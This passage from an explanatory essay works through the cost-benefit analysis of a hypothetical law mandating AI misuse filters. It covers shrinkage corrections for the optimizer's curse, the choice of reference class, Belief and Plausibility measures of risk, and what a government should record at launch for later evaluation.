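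There is good evidence that such corrections help when the record is large. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Shrinking every first result towards zero by one general rule brought it 12 per cent closer to the repeat result on average, while a method that shrank extreme results less brought it 21 per cent closer. The general rule had shrunk some real successes too much. In simulations where a few effects were very large, the general rule could do worse than no correction, so a government that shrinks every estimate heavily might miss a rare safeguard that works extremely well.

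Meta could learn from its own past experiments, but AI safeguards have no such record, so the 15 per cent in the example would in practice be partly a guess. titotal lists other difficulties, such as correlated errors. The same testers may have overrated all the filters, for example. That would weaken the optimizer's curse, because no filter's estimate would be inflated much more than the others', but the shared error would remain.

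The formula also can't correct for a biased selection of tests. According to Mudd and colleagues, a well-chosen correction is enough when someone launches the best of many different changes, but not when someone tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the tests it passed. If a developer tested its filter ten times and submitted the best three results, the government would need to see the other seven, or at least to model how the developer chose which to submit.

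Another risk is correcting twice for the same problem. titotal notes that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because so much of the evidence comes from one experiment. titotal thinks adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake. If the advisers had already lowered an estimate from 90 to 50 per cent because of how similar filters performed, they should not then average it with those filters' track record.

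### Who chooses the similar measures

The choice of reference class, the group of similar measures used for comparison, can determine the decision. In the next table, the new filter's estimate is always 60 per cent with an error of 20 points, and only the reference class changes.

| Reference class | Average effectiveness | Standard deviation | Corrected estimate | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
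| Filters that developers have published results for | 50% | 10 points | 52% | $1,048 million |
| All filters that outsiders have measured in use | 15% | 10 points | 24% | $484 million |
| All attempts to stop skilled attackers with software | 5% | 5 points | 8% | $166 million |

A developer selling the filter would prefer the first row, and a company that doesn't want to install one would prefer the third, in which the law fails. Each could use its preferred row without falsifying anything. They would have just as much choice among real security measures. Login checks stopped about 99 per cent of break-ins in Microsoft's data, while phishing training barely changed what employees clicked on. Someone could argue that an AI filter resembles either.

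The standard deviation is easier to manipulate without anyone noticing. With an average of 15 per cent, a standard deviation of 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 18 per cent, and one of 20 points gives 38 per cent. Calling past results "highly variable" rather than "very consistent" can therefore roughly double the estimate.

The best protection is probably to choose the reference class before anyone knows the new filter's estimate, under a written rule that includes failures as well as successes. The rule should also require measured results, because an average of forecasts would carry over their optimism. If two classes are defensible, the government should see the result for each. It needs a reason for preferring one class only if the law passes under that class and fails under the other. Letting the measure's supporters choose one class and its opponents another would at least make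 the disagreement visible.

### The case against a single probability

Every step so far has treated the 2 per cent risk as a number to multiply. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much the person giving it doesn't know.

Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports only one-sixth confidence in rolling one. The three unseen sides could all have stars, so the probability could be as high as four-sixths. Lohn calls the one-sixth Belief and the four-sixths Plausibility, terms from an established branch of mathematics called evidence theory.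 The gap between them comes from ignorance, and it would close if the person saw the other three sides.

For AI risks, he proposes splitting an expert's view into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. In the invented case, two advisers might both give 2 per cent:

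| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Second adviser | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.95 | 2% | 95.1% |

Suppose two advisers both tell a government that the chance of an attack is 2 per cent. The first thinks she understands the situation well enough to say that an attack is unlikely. The second has hardly any evidence either way, so one good study could change his answer completely. The government can't see this difference if it hears only the number.

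People can also give very different probabilities while agreeing on how strong the evidence for an outcome is. Lohn discusses a study in which one group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and another at 25 per cent. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. He doesn't claim that they did, because nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

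Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' answers can give different results. In one of his examples, one expert assigns 15 per cent to a catastrophe and 85 per cent to no catastrophe, and another assigns 20 and 80 per cent. One rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4 per cent and another gives 32 per cent. He also concedes that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probability, which they have practised more.

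The main reply is that the government must still decide whether to pass the law. If it accepts the other inputs in the original estimate and rejects the law on economic grounds, it acts as if the risk were below 0.6 per cent. That threshold may be low enough that the government doesn't need a precise probability. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes the economist Chad Jones as saying that people don't have to believe the risk is 90 per cent before they act, since even a 1 per cent risk would justify economically large measures.

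A government that estimates the risk as a range still needs a threshold. If the risk lies somewhere between 0.2 and 6 per cent, the law is not worth its cost at the low end but is well worth it at the high end. One way to decide without weighting the possibilities is to choose the option whose worst mistake costs least. Passing the law when the risk is 0.2 per cent wastes about $200 million, while rejecting it when the risk is 6 per cent forgoes about $2.7 billion, so a government using this method would pass it. But the result depends on the ends of the range. If an opponent persuaded the government that the risk could not exceed 0.9 per cent, the worst cost of rejecting the law would fall to about $150 million, which is less than the $200 million that passing it could waste, and the government would reject it.

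Some benefits have no agreed monetary value. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes how the US Department of Transportation justified a rule on rear visibility in cars by pointing to benefits it could not quantify, such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of accidentally running over their own child. A break-even calculation can show how much such benefits would have to be worth to justify the cost. With the least favourable reference class, the filter law costs $300 million and prevents $166 million of damage, so anyone who supports it has to argue that its other benefits are worth at least $134 million.

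Lohn's questions are most useful for deciding what to do next. If the experts are uncertain mostly because they lack knowledge, research may change the decision, and a law with an expiry date makes sense. If they understand the danger well and the outcome depends mostly on chance, waiting for more evidence would help little.

### What to record at launch

In the invented case, the government passes the law using the more cautious figure of 24 per cent for field effectiveness. People can check this and most of the other inputs later if the government writes them down first. Dudley (2025), commenting on draft White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis, suggested adding advice on how to design regulations for learning and later evaluation. For the filter, the record could include:

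| Input | Recorded value | What to check in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk through hosted models | 60% | Share of known serious misuse that involved a hosted model |
| Coverage | 80% | Which hosts run the filter, weighted by how much misuse each had before |
| Field effectiveness | 24%, with a 90% range of 9–39% | Misuse among randomly chosen groups of accounts that get the filter early or late |
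| Displaced share | 30% | Blocked users who reappear with other hosts or turn to downloaded models |
| Adoption without the law | 40% | What similar companies do in countries without such a law |
| Risk without the filter | 2% | No direct check, though the number of smaller attacks gives some indication |

The misuse figures for each host must date from before the law. The government should also record the exact definition of the harm, the AI models that the estimate covers, and who supplied each number and why. Otherwise, if the filter does less than expected, nobody will be able to tell whether the advisers misjudged it or companies released more capable models.

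The record should also include the estimates for the nine rejected filters. If other countries adopt some of those filters, researchers can check whether the government's estimates were too high in general or only for the one it chose.

The record should also state what result would lead the government to repeal the law. Suppose the first-year comparison will measure field effectiveness with an error of 5 percentage points. Combining that measurement with the 24 per cent estimate, using the same formula, gives a figure below the 15 per cent break-even point only if the measurement is below about 12 per cent. The law could therefore state that the filter requirement ends if the measurement is under 12 per cent, and name an outside body to do the measuring.
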